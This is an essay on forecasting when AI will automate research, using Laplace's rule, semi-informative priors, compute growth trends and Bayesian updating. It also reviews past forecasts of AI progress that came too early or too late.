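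The rule looks much less sensible at the start. In 1956, before any failures, it would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten, which is too high for almost any ambitious project. Tom Davidson, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, addressed this in a 2021 report on "semi-informative priors". He kept Laplace's method of learning from failure but chose a lower chance for the first year, based on reference classes such as how often serious research fields achieve their main ambition and how long well-known mathematical conjectures stay open.

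If the first-year chance is f, the chance of success within the next k years, after n years of failure, is

k / (n + k + 1/f − 1)

| First-year chance | Chance of success by 1966, seen from 1956 | Chance of success by 2036, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 6% |
| 1 in 300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the estimate is about 3%. Seventy years of failure have hardly changed it, because someone who expected to wait for centuries would learn little from them. The estimate depends almost entirely on the choice of reference class, and reasonable people could choose classes that give anything from 1% to 6%.

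### Counting effort instead of years

Counting each year as one attempt gives 1960, when a few dozen people worked on AI with very little computing power, the same weight as 2026. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used to train frontier models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At fivefold growth, the largest training run of one year uses four times as much computing power as the largest runs of all earlier years combined, so the failures before 2010 are very weak evidence about what today's computers can do.

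An alternative is to count research effort instead of years. If yearly effort has grown by 10% a year since 1956 and continues to do so, the next ten years will contain 1.6 times as much effort as the past 70. If each unit of effort counts as an attempt, Laplace's rule gives a 61% chance of success by 2036, instead of 12%. Starting with a chance of 1 in 300 also gives 61%, because after so many attempts the starting value no longer matters.

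That seems too generous, since a thousand people working on the same problem don't make a thousand separate attempts. Davidson's version counts each 1% increase in the total effort to date as one attempt. With the same 10% growth and a chance of 1 in 300 for the first attempt, it gives about 7%, compared with 61% from the other way of counting the same effort.

Computing power can replace effort in the calculation, but the result depends on how long computing power keeps growing. If it grows fivefold each year for ten years, it will increase about ten million times, or by seven factors of ten. If the computing power needed for full automation is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 20 factors of ten, the chance of reaching it by 2036 is 7/20, or 35%. If growth stops after four years, the chance is 14%. Bengio and colleagues expect that chips and electricity can support the present growth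 rate until 2030, but they are less sure that investors will keep paying for it.

The range of 20 factors of ten is arbitrary. In 2020 Cotra tried to replace such guesses with estimates of how much computation the human brain does, and got a median date of about 2050 for AI that transforms the economy. Sarma and colleagues report that the same approach with newer data gives dates around 2030. They also warn that estimates of the brain's computation vary by several factors of ten, and that modest changes to them can move the date by decades. METR's eight-parameter model gets its date of about 2032 by projecting growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms directly, without estimating the brain's computation.

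### How much the trends should count

To update a prior, or starting estimate, a forecaster estimates how many times more likely the recent evidence would be if full automation were less than ten years away than if it were further off. Multiplying the prior odds by that ratio gives the new odds.

| How many times likelier the evidence is if automation is near | Starting from 3% | Starting from 12% |
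|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 41% |
| 30 | 48% | 80% |
| 100 | 76% | 93% |

The same calculation can also show how strong the evidence must be to justify a given forecast. Clark gives a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028, about two and a half years after he wrote. For a period of that length, Laplace's rule gives about 3.4%, and a prior like Davidson's gives about 0.7%. To raise the probability to 60%, the evidence has to be about 40 times more likely if the forecast is right than if it is wrong when starting from Laplace's rule, and about 220 times when starting from the Davidson-style prior. These ratios are large but not absurd after a year in which AI wrote most of Anthropic's code.

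Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would do very well on benchmarks while people still did essential work. On their view, a longer time horizon is almost as likely whether automation is near or far, so it should barely change the odds. Agents that finished open-ended projects to experts' satisfaction would be much stronger evidence that automation is near, because people who expect slow progress don't predict that. Time horizons, coding scores and mathematical proofs all improve when the underlying models do, so forecasters who treat them as independent evidence count the same cause several times. If each has a likelihood ratio of five, forecasters can't simply multiply the three to get 125.

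For AI R&D, the trends should outweigh any prior based on counting years. We can now directly measure how much of the work AI does, and a forecaster who stays near 3% has to explain why those measurements should change the estimate so little. The choice of prior still matters, as the table shows, but less than the disagreement about the ratio. The prior deserves more weight in fields where there is less to measure. Almost no AI has run a research cycle in field ecology or clinical medicine, so the rate at which ambitious goals succeed is still a reasonable starting estimate for those subjects.

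### Forecasts that were too early

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In the late 1950s he and his colleague Allen Newell had forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took until 1997, about four times as long. The chess forecast was wrong only about how long it would take, though people often cite such failures as a reason to distrust all forecasts of advanced AI.

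Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI from the 1950s onwards. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of when the prediction was made, and experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts. Forecasters may favour about 20 years because it is soon enough to be interesting and late enough that nobody will hold them to it. The collection was small and not a random sample. Still, respondents to the 2023 survey put its main event 24 years away, and the 2026 panel also gave 24 years. Both estimates fall within the same 15-to-25-year range, which is a little worrying.

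Company leaders and famous scientists have made wrong predictions more recently. AI Forecast Ledger (2026) grades prominent public predictions, and by September four of the five it had settled were wrong: that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site looks for the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about careful forecasters. The prediction about code also seems to have been wrong mostly about timing, since Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's merged code by May 2026.

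In 2016 Hiroaki Kitano, a Japanese systems biologist, proposed building AI that makes discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, and he later set 2050 as the target date. Like OpenAI's target of March 2028, this is a goal rather than a forecast, and it is too early to judge whether it will be met. The 2024 chemistry prize went partly to the people behind AlphaFold, but they had chosen the problem and designed the system. Kitano's AI would have to do much more of that itself.

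### Forecasts that were too late

More recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI's abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores predictions from a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

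Better language models raised all four scores, so the superforecasters' error is closer to one bad miss than to four. If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have made the combination a 1-in-32,000 event. The same people don't underestimate every kind of progress. They expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did.

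The newer panel has made similar mistakes. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure of 33% soon after the survey closed, though that meant solving only five of 15 problems.

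In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and Todd's own forecasts were also too low. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they promised in six months usually took between six and 18 months. Applying the same ratio to OpenAI's goal for an automated researcher would put it between March 2028 and early 2033, although a rule that works for six months may not work for several years.

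Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people, mostly readers of an AI newsletter, who did well at predicting results for the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, their median forecast was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. They were almost as close on RE-Bench, but were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test and seven too high on SWE-bench. They also underestimated the combined annual revenue of three AI companies, predicting $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

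Half of this group expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, 17 years earlier than the date researchers gave in the 2023 survey for a similar definition. Members who gave later dates predicted the 2025 benchmarks just as well, so the group's good results don't show that 2030 is right. The two camps did equally well because people can agree about next year's scores but disagree about what those scores mean. Similarly, accuracy on short-run questions in the 2022 tournament had no clear relation to participants' views on long-term risks.

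### What the misses can and can't justify

Forecasts of AI's test scores have recently been too low, while forecasts that AI would replace people have often been too high. Full automation of research involves both, so a forecast of when it will happen should correct for both errors. It should assume that AI will pass the next well-defined test sooner than most experts say, but allow extra time between passing tests and doing the whole job unsupervised.

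Until human-level AI arrives, every settled forecast of its date will have been too early, however skilled the forecaster. A prediction that it would arrive by 1985 has already failed, but a prediction for 2100 can't fail until AI arrives early or the century ends. Simon's mistake is a good reason to be wary of narrow ranges, but it is weak evidence that today's forecasts are also too early.

Forecasters should use simple methods more than they do. In the 2022 tournament, individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly and are therefore easy to predict this way. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, but it still didn't clearly beat the formula. A forecaster predicting a time horizon or a benchmark score over the next year or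 two should therefore start from the trend and depart from it only for a specific reason. This method can't yet predict when AI will choose its own research questions well, because nobody has measured that ability for long enough to have a trend.
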